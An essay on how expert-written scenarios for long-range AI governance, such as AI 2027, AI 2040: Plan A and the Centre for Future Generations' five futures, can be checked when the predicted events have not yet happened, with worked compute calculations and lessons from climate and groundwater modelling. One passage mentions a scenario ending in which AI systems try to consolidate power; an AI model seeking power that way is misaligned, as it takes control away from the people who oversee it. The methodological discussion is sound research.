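# Validating expert-written scenarios for long-range AI governance without historical precedent

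## Scenarios, forecasts and the missing record

Long-range AI governance means deciding, years ahead, which laws, institutions and international agreements should be in place when AI systems are far more capable than today's. The people who do this work plan with scenarios. A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, usually as a story with dates, actors and turning points, and often with numbers from a model. The British government publishes a set of AI scenarios for its own departments, and think tanks and small research groups publish others.

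Many of these scenarios depend on events that have never happened, such as AI systems taking over the research that produces better AI systems, or reaching *superintelligence*. Superintelligence means ability far beyond the best humans at almost every intellectual task. A central bank can judge its forecasters by comparing their inflation forecasts with decades of recorded inflation. No such record exists for superintelligence, yet governments may have to make decisions based on these scenarios.

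### The vocabulary

Treating AI scenarios as forecasts causes a good deal of confusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines a scenario in its glossary as a "plausible description of how the future may develop" based on coherent and consistent assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Someone who publishes a scenario is therefore not claiming that it is the most likely future. In *Plateau*, one of five stories in *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, developers run out of good training data and AI ends up as useful but narrow products. The Centre offers the story as a way to test policies, not as a prediction.

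A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a way that someone can later score. In a 2026 interview, published as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research and development. He thinks it about as likely as not to have happened by then. We will be able to check at the end of 2028, although one miss on an even bet would be weak evidence about his judgement.

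Climate scientists distinguish forecasts from projections. A climate forecast estimates how the climate will actually evolve from a given starting state, while a climate projection simulates its response to an assumed path of emissions, according to the IPCC definitions in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms*. The economic model behind the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* similarly projects that world output will grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, assuming that governments have negotiated severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Because the figure is conditional on those limits, it is neither right nor wrong if governments never negotiate them.

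That figure is also a model output, meaning a number produced by an explicit calculation. Some forecasts are model outputs too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, describes models that extrapolate from trends in chips, investment and training computation. Their central estimates fall in the 2030s for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

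An expert narrative, by contrast, is a scenario told as a sequence of events and written or reviewed by people who know the field. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Such narratives usually include numbers. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company trains a system called Agent-1 with 4 × 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That is 200 times the figure *AI 2027* gives for GPT-4.

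Scenarios also differ in purpose. Planners use exploratory scenarios to work out what could happen. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, ranging from *Slow Burn*, in which progress slows, to *Take-Off*, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Office gives no likelihoods, and it leaves out any intervention by the British government so that departments can test their own policies in each scenario.

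A recommended-path scenario, which the academic literature calls *normative*, shows how a desired outcome could come about. *Plan A* is one. The usual technique is backcasting, in which planners start from the outcome they want and reason back to the steps it requires. In *Anticipating futures*, a review of how different disciplines think about the future, Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025) caution that listing what needs doing is separate from finding out whether anyone can do it.

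### From nuclear war to climate

The management magazine *strategy+business* traces the scenario method to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. As with long-range AI governance, Kahn had no past cases to extrapolate from, because no two countries had ever fought with such weapons on both sides. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) described a scenario as an imagined chain of events that "could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Meanwhile, in France, Gaston Berger was developing stories of desirable futures to guide public policy, an early form of the recommended path.

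Royal Dutch Shell brought scenarios into business in the early 1970s because it was dissatisfied with forecasting. Pierre Wack, who helped found the practice there, observed that forecasts tend to fail just when a company needs them most. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that forecasters usually assume tomorrow's world will be much like today's, which works until something large changes. In 1972, a year before the oil shock, Shell's planners foresaw an energy crisis, and the method's reputation in business still depends heavily on that one success.

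Climate research then combined the stories with large models. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's use of the method, counts four generations of scenarios. The IPCC began around 1990 with four scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions, intended as inputs for climate models. By 2000 it had forty, grouped under four storylines. The present framework pairs five storylines with figures for population and economic growth, and modellers calculate emissions from those.

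The use of the IPCC's 1992 scenarios is directly relevant to AI. The set contained six scenarios, with explicit advice to use the full range, but researchers often used a single high-emission scenario, IS92a, as their baseline. They treated a published possibility as an expectation, although nobody had produced any new evidence for it.

### The AI scenarios

Detailed AI scenarios of this kind are recent. In August 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the years 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, taking the previous years as given, because real events run forwards, whereas most authors know their ending and arrange the story to reach it. He fully expected the world to diverge from his account quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues later credited the post with foreseeing sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year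 before ChatGPT. The post also described a surge of AI-generated propaganda that had not materialised by 2025, as Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote the sequel, conceded in *Introducing AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published that sequel, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. In the story, coding agents become good enough during 2027 to speed up AI research itself, superintelligence follows within about a year, and the United States and China race each other throughout. The story has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown". *AI 2027* recommends neither and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy".

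This goal makes *AI 2027* an awkward case. It has the form of a scenario, since the authors acknowledge that they depict one of many possible futures, but they are aiming at a forecaster's target. Even then, the year in the title is weaker than it looks. It was the single most likely year for AGI in the authors' view at the time of publication, while their medians lay somewhat later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast outcome, which leaves roughly four chances in five that events move more slowly. A reader who scores 2027 as the predicted date is scoring a stronger claim than the authors made. (The model behind their dates has problems of its own, which need separate treatment.)

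Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, which covers a range of futures in five scenarios. The scenarios, published by the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, differ mainly in whether AI-automated research produces rapid growth in capability and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two possible endings. They are written for policymakers who want to know which of their policies would work in several different futures. The Centre credits Shell, the IPCC's storylines and Kokotajlo's 2021 post as influences.

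*AI 2040: Plan A* followed in July 2026. Its six named authors are Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo, all from the earlier team, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The scenario depicts a deal between the American and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it should serve as a minimum standard, so that voters who hear a politician's proposal for AI can ask whether it would lead to an outcome at least as good.

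### Three ways to lack a precedent

People who call advanced AI unprecedented can mean at least three things, and each leaves a different amount of evidence to work with.

Lack of precedent most plainly means that no AI system has yet taken over all of AI research or become superintelligent. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among relevantly similar past events. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, points out that nobody can compute one here by counting how often humanity has safely made the transition to transformative AI and how often it has failed, since no such transition has been attempted. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their own task of predicting how superhuman AI will unfold impossible for a related reason. They compare it to predicting the course of a third world war, but say that superhuman AI differs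 even more from past case studies.

History offers analogues for other parts of the future, but people dispute how useful they are. Electrification is often used to estimate how fast AI will spread through the economy. People who expect AI to spread slowly can cite the decades that factory owners took, after the first power stations, to rebuild their plants around electric motors. Others can reply that AI, unlike electric motors, can help with research to improve the technology itself. The Centre for Future Generations makes a similar point, listing AI-enabled research among the features of the field that limit the use of historical analogies.

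Nuclear arms control serves the same purpose for agreements between rivals. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on *Plan A*, describes the plan as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal. Alexander uses past treaties to guess how long such a deal might hold. The START agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely two years, which is a very wide range to plan with. Chips also differ from warheads. A warhead hidden today will be about as dangerous in ten years, but Alexander notes that chips and algorithms improve every year, so a small hidden stock of computing hardware could eventually train a system that today needs a data centre the size of a city. The treaties may be poor evidence about chips, but I think they are still relevant as evidence about how governments behave under inspection.

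Finally, the precursors of an unprecedented event may already be visible. The Government Office for Science cites measurements of AI models' *time horizon* by METR, an organisation that evaluates such models. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For software tasks at a success rate of about 50%, the horizon of leading models rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months between those two points. The Office adds that the measure covers one type of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy elsewhere.

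There is also more direct evidence. Sarma and colleagues record that when OpenAI released a coding model in February 2026, it described the model as its first to have been "instrumental in creating itself". So some of the progress toward automated AI research can already be measured, but nobody can yet observe whether partial automation will lead smoothly to full automation or stall at some step that still needs people.

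In long-range AI governance, a single long scenario passes through all three situations. *AI 2027* opens with unreliable but useful agents, which readers could check within months. In the middle, the American government gives AI companies a role similar to that of defence contractors, and China steals a leading model; both events have arguable historical parallels. The story ends in superintelligence. Precursors alone could support a rule for next year's chatbots, but not a plan that runs to 2040. Because each period builds on the one before, the story moves from its best-evidenced part to the part that most concerns governments. Researchers disagree about whether any test of such a story counts as *validation*, which means showing that a scenario or model is good enough for a stated use.

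### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Forecasts of AI progress have changed too quickly for a cautious government to wait or to plan around the best one available. Sarma and colleagues report that, in the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. They recommend treating forecasts the way defence planners treat contingencies. Those planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, because the attack is plausible, its consequences would be severe and the preparations take time.

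Scenarios give that kind of preparation specific futures to work from. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a workshop planned for July 2026 for people from unions, industry and civil society. Participants would imagine themselves in two versions of 2030, one with slow AI progress and one with fast, then work back to what they would need to start in 2026 under either. Such a group can find work worth starting without first settling which version is coming.

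The case for acting early is strongest when preparing for an event takes longer than the event itself. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a development that might otherwise take "just a single year" would take perhaps a decade under *Plan A*. Any deal like *Plan A* depends on equipment that lets each country monitor the other's data centres, and Alexander estimates that this equipment would take one to two years to get ready. If both estimates are right, a government that waited for that single year to begin would probably not have the equipment until the year was over.

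## How expert narratives and model outputs are combined

Readers can compare Larsen's single year with Alexander's one to two years only because both men put numbers on parts of a story. Many scenarios go further and combine a whole narrative with model output. Most of the experience with this comes from environmental research on land use, water, energy and climate.

### Story and simulation

The usual method in that field is Story-and-Simulation, which the environmental scientist Joseph Alcamo set out in the 2000s. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, describes it as a loop. A panel drafts several storylines covering a range of futures. The team identifies the driving forces in each storyline, such as population or diet, and turns them into inputs for a computer model, which modellers run for each storyline. The panel then revises the storylines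 in light of the results, and the modellers adjust the inputs and run the model again. They repeat this until the storylines and model results agree.

Suppose a panel writes a scenario in which Europe turns a third of its farmland into forest and also stops importing food. Each change sounds reasonable on its own, and the panel might never notice from the prose that they conflict. A land-use model might calculate that the remaining farmland cannot feed the population. The panel then has to revise the story by planting less forest, assuming better harvests or changing what people eat.

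The error can also be in the model. If the modellers assumed harvests that were too poor, the panel has revised a good story to match a flawed model. The loop makes the story and the model consistent, which is useful, but both could still be wrong.

### Turning words into parameters

The hardest step is turning the storyline's words into numbers the model can use. Often a modeller simply chooses a number for a phrase such as "rapid growth", so the result depends on what one person took the phrase to mean.

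Fuzzy set theory offers a more systematic way to combine narratives with model outputs. It suits words like "high", which have no sharp cutoff, because it lets something belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1 instead of only fully or not at all. For example, a 40% rise might count as a "high increase" to degree 0.3.

Researchers on IMPRESSIONS, an EU-funded climate project, used the technique in scenarios for Europe, Scotland, Hungary, Iberia and Central Asia. At two-day workshops, participants developed the stories and agreed in groups on words to describe the trend in each variable, such as a "low increase" in food imports. Each participant then wrote down the range of percentages they meant by the phrase. There was time for only three or four variables.

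The researchers built a membership curve for each phrase from these answers. They gave the median answer a membership of 1 and the lowest and highest answers a membership of 0. They then used the curve's centre of gravity as the single number for the model. For a triangular curve, this is the average of the lowest, median and highest answers.

In a made-up example, a panel expects "rapid growth" in the computation used for the largest AI training run. The lowest estimate is a doubling each year, the median is a tripling and the highest is a sevenfold rise, so the centre of gravity is (2 + 3 + 7) / 3 = 4. If the highest estimate had been 4, the centre of gravity would have been 3. Over four years, a yearly factor of 3 gives 81-fold growth and a factor of 4 gives 256-fold, so one panellist's higher estimate roughly triples the result.

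For European food imports, the IMPRESSIONS researchers arrived at these values, all relative to 2010:

| Phrase | Value for the model |
|---|---|
| High increase | +88% |
| Low increase | +22% |
| No change | 0% |
| Low decrease | −27% |
| High decrease | −63% |

In one storyline, participants chose a low increase in imports for both 2025 and 2055 and a high decrease by 2100. These choices set the model's imports at 22% above the 2010 level in 2025 and 2055, and 63% below it in 2100.

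The researchers also wanted a spread of values around each number. A nearly flat distribution, with every value in the range about equally likely, fitted the answers well. They preferred it because a bell curve would have added an assumption that no participant had made.

Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 10, but the ratings were not obviously related to how reasonable their numbers were. In Central Asia, participants gave extreme figures for economic growth and kept to them even when the researchers offered trends from existing models instead. The researchers settled on the highest growth their models could represent, so the limits of the software determined part of the scenario. In the European and Scottish cases, scientists stood in for the stakeholders, so those cases are weaker evidence that ordinary participants can provide these numbers.

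An earlier European exercise with the same technique achieved full agreement between the words in the stories and the numbers in the model. But the numbers changed considerably from one round to the next, and the researchers recommended at least two rounds and preferably three. The technique preserves what the panel meant by "low increase", but it cannot show whether imports will in fact rise by 22%.

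### Numbers added to a drafted story

The Centre for Future Generations worked in a different order on *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. It drafted the stories year by year, then estimated two sets of figures to match them: the size of the largest training run completed each year, and how far AI can automate AI research. The Centre calls these figures "quantitative descriptions".

All the compute curves start from xAI's Grok 3, which the Centre treats as the largest training run of 2024, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Each scenario then gets a yearly growth factor and a slowdown factor, which reduces growth over time as developers run short of electricity, chips and data, and as signal delays between processors start to matter.

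| Scenario | Main idea | Yearly growth | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | 3 | 0.8 |
| Diplomacy | A major incident slows development | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Arms Race | The US and China compete | 3.25 | 0.875 |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research | 3.5 | 0.9 |

The two factors fit more than one calculation. On a steep reading, the slowdown shrinks the whole growth factor each year, so Take-off has growth of 3.5 in 2025, 3.5 × 0.9 = 3.15 in 2026, and so on. The run in 2028 is then 4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5⁴ × 0.9⁶, or about 3.7 × 10²⁸ operations. Here is the whole curve on that reading:

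| Year | Growth factor | Largest run in Take-off (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | 3.50 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2026 | 3.15 | 5.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 2.84 | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028 | 2.55 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 2.30 | 8.4 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 2.07 | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |

On a gentler reading, the slowdown reduces only the actual growth, which is the part of the factor above 1. Take-off then reaches 2.9 × 10²⁹ in 2030, less than twice the figure on the steep reading. Plateau changes far more, because on the steep reading its largest run peaks in 2027 and shrinks almost to the size of Grok 3 by 2030. On the gentler reading it keeps growing to 1.1 × 10²⁸, about twenty times larger. Anyone reusing the curves therefore needs the Centre's table of yearly growth rates as well as the two factors.

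The numbers make the stories more precise. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, one of the two endings of Plateau, the United States, the EU and China pass laws in 2028 against the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is less than a quarter of the baseline, a 2024 training run of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the laws would not be limited to the most advanced systems, as a description without numbers might suggest. A policymaker could use these figures to discuss whether such a law is too strict and to compare its reach across all five scenarios.

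The compute growth curves do not test the stories, because the Centre chose the curves to fit them. It set the growth factors by comparing the scenarios with one another, then adjusted the curves to match the plot. In one ending of Arms Race, an invasion of Taiwan pulls compute growth below the trend. If the Centre had written a milder invasion, it would have drawn a smaller dip. In one ending of Take-off, AI systems trying to consolidate power push growth above the trend in 2031 and 2032. The Centre acknowledges this and advises readers to look at the differences between scenarios rather than at any single figure.

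The second set of figures works the same way. It uses RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven machine-learning research tasks, on which the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. The curves start at 0.75, the best score of 2024. The Centre then adds roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones, and expects the benchmark to stop being informative at about 1.7. Four years at the faster rate bring the Take-off scenario to between 1.55 and 1.75 in 2028, which fits its narrative well.

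However, the Centre also puts Take-off at 1.21 for 2025, in line with the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is a rise of 0.46 in the first year, about twice the stated step. Three more full steps would take the score past the ceiling by 2028. A reader could easily miss the conflict because the story involves only a fast rise followed by a plateau, which is consistent with either figure.

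A number can test a scenario only if it is calculated independently of that scenario. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written for *AI 2027*, comes closer to this. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so that company's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of another AI scenario, draws heavily on this forecast, as well as on supply bottlenecks and announced data centres. It notes that the earlier forecast does not presuppose the AI Futures Project's other predictions about AI progress. That forecast had global AI computing reaching 435 gigawatts by 2030. A scenario that required twice as much would need a justification for the difference.

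The Centre compares its own growth factors for the largest training run with the 3.4, although the 3.4 covers all the computing power available to a company. The AI Futures Project expects companies to move computing power towards other uses, such as running AI researchers, so the largest training run could grow more slowly than the company's total.

### Starting from the model

Analysts can also run the model first and write the stories last. The best-known technique is scenario discovery, which researchers at RAND helped develop. Analysts give each uncertain input a range and run the model hundreds or thousands of times on different combinations. They mark the runs that end in an outcome of interest, such as the failure of a policy, and use an algorithm to find a few input ranges that contain most of the marked runs and few others. They then write a story about a world with inputs in those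 ranges. A related approach, *Scope, Simulation and Story*, is named for its steps in order.

The Centre's compute formula is simple enough to illustrate the method. In this example, the growth factor ranges from 2.5 to 3.5 and the slowdown factor from 0.7 to 0.9, with all combinations equally likely. The cases of interest are those in which the largest run exceeds 10²⁸ operations in 2030. On the steep reading, slightly more than half of all combinations meet this condition.

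An analyst now looks for a simple rule that picks out these combinations. If she keeps only slowdown factors of at least 0.8, about 90% of the remaining combinations exceed the mark, and they include about 84% of all the combinations that exceed it. If she keeps only growth factors of at least 3, the corresponding figures are about 67% and 62%. How quickly growth fades therefore matters more than how fast it starts, at least within these ranges. The analyst would write one story in which power stations and chip factories keep up with demand, and another in which they do not.

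This gives the writers less freedom to build scenarios around whatever they find most vivid, but it also makes them dependent on the model. On the gentle reading of the same formula, every combination exceeds 10²⁸ operations, so there is nothing to discover. The formula also contains only a starting point and two factors, so no number of runs could produce an invasion of Taiwan. I suspect this second limit is more serious for AI, because the events that worry governments most are often ones that nobody knows how to put into an equation, though a panel of experts can at least describe them.

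### Traceability and consistency

Kosow identifies traceability and consistency as the two main weaknesses of combined scenarios. A scenario is traceable if people who did not help make it can follow the reasoning from its assumptions to its results. Most policymakers who use a scenario did not help make it, so they need to follow that reasoning to judge whether to rely on it.

Writers of stories often leave their assumptions unstated, a problem that Alcamo himself acknowledged. Some models are not public, and according to research that Kosow cites, even public ones can contain hundreds of implicit assumptions. Another scenario researcher, Kemp-Benedict, hopes that combining stories and models will help, because a mathematical model forces writers to define their terms. Kosow thinks it is equally plausible that the combination keeps the difficulties of both and adds new ones.

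*Possible Futures* is more transparent than many scenarios because the Centre publishes its baseline, growth factors and a list of exceptions for particular endings. However, an outsider cannot reconstruct why Diplomacy should grow by a factor of 3.25 and Big AI by 3, because the explanation is a comparison between storylines that depends on the team's judgement.

The upper limit is also unclear. The Centre cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, for the claim that training runs of up to 10²⁹ operations will probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* gives 2 × 10²⁹. On the steep reading, the Take-off curve falls between these two limits, so it is feasible only under the higher one.

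Numbers can also make a scenario look better supported than it is. In its funding application *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, the Centre for Future Generations described a planned dashboard linking its scenarios to indicators such as world GDP and unemployment, and wrote that the dashboard "provides credibility". It may well make the scenarios more credible to officials. But Kosow reports warnings from other researchers that scenarios combined with models suggest scientific quality while remaining very hard for outsiders to use. If the figures follow from the story, they give officials no further reason to trust it.

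Consistency is the other weakness. Texts on Story-and-Simulation often promise that the model will catch inconsistencies in the stories, but Kosow finds that few explain how. A model can check only the parts of a story that it covers. Kosow also identifies four meanings of consistency in one account of the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study of the natural world: agreement with current knowledge, agreement within a storyline, agreement between storyline and model, and agreement between different models. In PRELUDE, a project on European land use, the team had trouble matching the assumptions in its stories to the inputs of its model.

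The narrative in *Possible Futures* departs from its compute model even in the part the model covers. In Take-off, the most advanced models of summer 2028 have training budgets above 10²⁹ operations. The steep reading gives 3.7 × 10²⁸ for that year. Even four years of growth at a constant factor of 3.5 a year would give only 6.9 × 10²⁸. None of the exceptions the Centre lists would raise the 2028 figure.

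The numbers in the story and the curve may not conflict, because the story refers to total budgets, with a large share spent after the initial training, while the curve shows only the largest single run in a year. The budgets may include several runs. If so, the curve does not describe the quantity in the story, and comparing the two will mislead readers.

Plateau has a similar problem. As 2027 begins, its leading company starts a training run with five times more compute than any public model, but the yearly growth factor for Plateau is never above 2.5. These figures are consistent only if some company had already trained an unreleased model at least twice as large as any public one. That is quite possible, since the curve includes unreleased models, but the storyline doesn't mention one.

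Most of the proposed remedies involve more documentation. Alcamo suggested diagrams that show which parts of a story influence which others. Other researchers want each scenario to include an account of its weak points and its authors' disagreements. Kosow examined two projects that replaced the free-form storyline with cross-impact balance analysis, a structured check of whether assumptions support one another, and then connected it to a simulation. The projects offered some new answers to both problems, though Kosow leaves open how far these qualities make a scenario more useful to policymakers.

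For Take-off, comparing the story with the model once more would probably have been enough. To reach 10²⁹ operations in 2028, the largest run would have to grow by a factor of at least 3.8 every year with no slowdown, or by a factor that starts at about 4.5 under the steep reading of the slowdown. Both are well above the growth factor of 3.4 that the AI Futures Project projected for the leading company's total computing power. Take-off could have defended the faster growth, moved the event to about 2030, or explained that the budgets cover more than one run.

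## What validation can mean when there are no outcomes to compare

Even if the Centre for Future Generations had matched its Take-off story perfectly to its compute curve, the events in the story would still lie in the future. A sceptic could dismiss any test of such a scenario with a short argument:

1. To validate a scenario is to compare it with what happened.
2. The events in scenarios of superintelligence have not happened.
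3. So nobody can validate these scenarios.

Kosow describes empirical validation of scenarios as "not possible and not appropriate" and treats consistency as a substitute that guards against arbitrary stories. On this view, validation is impossible because nobody can observe the future today, and inappropriate because scenario writers do not claim that their stories will come true. *AI 2027* is an exception because it aims for predictive accuracy. Whatever the writers claim, a government that spends money because of a scenario needs some reason to rely on it.

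### Matching the outcomes is not enough

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that comparing a model with outcomes would not settle whether it is valid, although the sceptic assumes it would. They were writing about computer models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which governments used for decisions such as where to bury toxic waste. A US appeals court had also found the government liable over emission limits for power plants because it had made no effort to learn how reliable its model was.

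Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, the premises contain everything relevant to the conclusion. In an open system, something the premises leave out can always affect the outcome. Suppose a woman promises to stay home and work on a paper if it rains. It rains, but a friend finds the house empty and concludes that she lied. In fact, she left because her mother had died. Her statement was honest but incomplete, and the friend could not distinguish that from a lie by checking whether she was home.

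A successful test is no more conclusive. If the friend finds her at home working, he cannot infer that it is raining, because she may have stayed in on a sunny day. Similarly, a modeller whose results match the measurements cannot infer that the model is right, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out. Modellers also tend to adjust a model until it fits. Some hydrologists tune a model on part of their data and "verify" it on the rest, but Oreskes and colleagues point out that the model usually fits the remaining data poorly, and the modellers then use that data to tune it again.

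Observations can confirm a model in the sense of lending it some support, which grows with the number and variety of the matches but is never complete. Hydrologists have taken models that others had declared valid and checked their predictions against later measurements. In a review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood the system, or the system had changed in a way they did not expect.

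AI forecasts pose a further difficulty that groundwater forecasts don't, because people react to them and can change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If *AI 2027* alarmed governments into slowing AI down, its failed predictions would be poor evidence that the story had been wrong.

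Even groundwater models with years of measurements lack validation in the strong sense, so sceptics cannot treat its absence as a flaw unique to AI scenarios. But a good record still gives a model partial support, and AI scenarios have no record that could give them support of this kind.

### Validity for a purpose

Another reply to the sceptic is that validation does not require showing that a model is true. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, defines it as showing that a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets stated performance requirements. The modeller has to state the purpose, criteria and context before the test. The model then either passes or fails, and it must be tested again for any new context. A model can pass and still be wrong about how nature works, because a false mechanism can sometimes give good predictions.

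Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, objects even to the claim that observations confirm a model. Modellers usually know from the start that a model is false in places, because they simplified it on purpose. Someone who hears that evidence supports the model may trust results that the evidence does not cover. Parker would test a narrower hypothesis, that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends on the user and the circumstances as well as on how well the model fits the world. Very accurate equations can fail as an explanation if they are too complicated for the people who need it.

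Climate scientists already judge models by the purpose they are used for. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that they gave some models in a recent generation less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

On this view, whether scenarios need a record of outcomes depends on their intended use. Officials who test policies on the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios need futures that could happen, differ from one another, and contain enough detail to show how a policy would fare. They can check much of that now. But for a minister who wants to know the year by which a licensing law must be in force, the sceptic is right, because nobody has a record showing that *AI 2027* or any rival predicts such dates accurately.

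The danger is that writers will choose a purpose their scenario is sure to meet, such as starting a conversation, which almost any vivid story can do. One hydrologist proposed that when the data are too uncertain to meet a performance criterion, modellers should replace the criterion with a more plausible one that is still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues ask who decides what is acceptable. Rykiel offers partial protection by requiring modellers to state their criteria explicitly, and considers failure to do so the most common problem with ecological models. "Predictive accuracy" alone does not meet this requirement, because it doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be.

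Even a modest purpose requires evidence about the world. Parker observes that people often use models for practical ends, such as flood protection, but that the models usually contribute by helping them predict or explain something. An official who tests a law against Take-off assumes that events like these could happen and that the law would affect them roughly as the official expects, and either assumption could be false.

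### What early evidence can support

The sceptic is right that the events at the end of these scenarios have not happened, but that is not true of everything in them. Any detailed scenario also contains smaller claims about chips, electricity or spending, and readers can check many of these much sooner. In Parker's account, evidence about a model can come from how it was built, how well its parts perform, indirect tests in other situations, or direct tests in the intended use, and only the last of these is impossible for superintelligence.

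The difficulty is applying a result from one situation to another. Scientists who model how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor can test the model without waiting for a breach, by checking it against releases of other materials in other places. But if the terrain at those sites was simple and the terrain around the reactor is complex, good test results may give the model only weak support, and the scientists have to argue that the difference does not matter.

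For AI scenarios, the difficult part begins when AI takes over AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe three views of what happens then. Some people expect continuous improvement over years, with plenty of visible warning. Others expect a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside one company. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to slow progress, so that a decade or more separates fully automated research from superintelligence. A growing role for AI in research would be consistent with all three views, and might even be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

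This is the earth scientists' problem of several models with the same output. An early success is weak evidence for a story if the event was almost as likely under its rivals. Suppose a planner considers two stories equally likely, one ending in rapid takeoff and the other in a long bottleneck. The planner puts the chance that AI will write most of a leading company's code by a certain date at 90% if the rapid story is true and 80% if the bottleneck story is true. When it happens, the odds in favour of the rapid story rise by a factor of 0.9/0.8, so its probability goes from 50% to about 53%. If the event had only a 30% chance under the bottleneck story, the probability of the rapid story would have risen to 75%.

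Small errors also grow with time. Suppose a company's computing power grows 3-fold a year and a forecaster assumes 3.4-fold. After one year the forecast is 13% too high, which nobody would notice if outside estimates were accurate only to within 20%. After ten years it is about 3.5 times too high.

Even the early evidence can mislead. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools from early 2025 than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is still a reason for caution about self-reports by researchers, which make up much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research.

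Failed predictions can be more informative than successful ones. When a prediction fails, something in the reasoning behind it is wrong, even if nobody can tell which part. If the early events in a scenario do not occur, the later events that depend on them lose support too.

### What exactly is under test

Validating a scenario can mean checking the process behind it, its internal logic, its component claims, its model, the coverage of the set it belongs to, or its usefulness for a decision. A scenario can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

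Without outcomes to compare, readers have little to judge a scenario by except the process that produced it. *The best of both worlds?* (Kosow, 2016) reports an argument from philosophers of science that readers can judge a scenario only by its ingredients and how its writers combined them, not by its output. The relevant evidence is a record of who took part, what they assumed and where they disagreed. The tabletop exercises and outside comments behind *AI 2027* are evidence of this kind, although a count of commenters does not show what they objected to or what the authors changed. The weight the experts' views deserve depends partly on their track records.

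An analyst can test a scenario's internal logic by comparing its parts. This is how the mismatch between training budgets and the compute curve in Take-off was found, without any information from 2028. Testing component claims requires outside evidence. For example, an analyst can compare the assumed growth in computing power with chip orders and power supply. Each claim can pass or fail separately.

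Checking the model involves two separate questions. The first is whether the code does what its authors intended, which Rykiel calls *verification* in a narrow technical sense. The second is whether the assumptions in the code are good enough for the intended use. A programmer can fully answer the first question for a small model without learning anything about the second.

Coverage is a property of the whole set of scenarios, so examining a single scenario, however carefully, will not reveal a gap. Kosow describes how Schweizer and Kriegler reconstructed the storylines that the IPCC published in 2000 and found several fully consistent scenarios that the IPCC had left out. They could assess the quality of the set in this way without knowing which future would occur.

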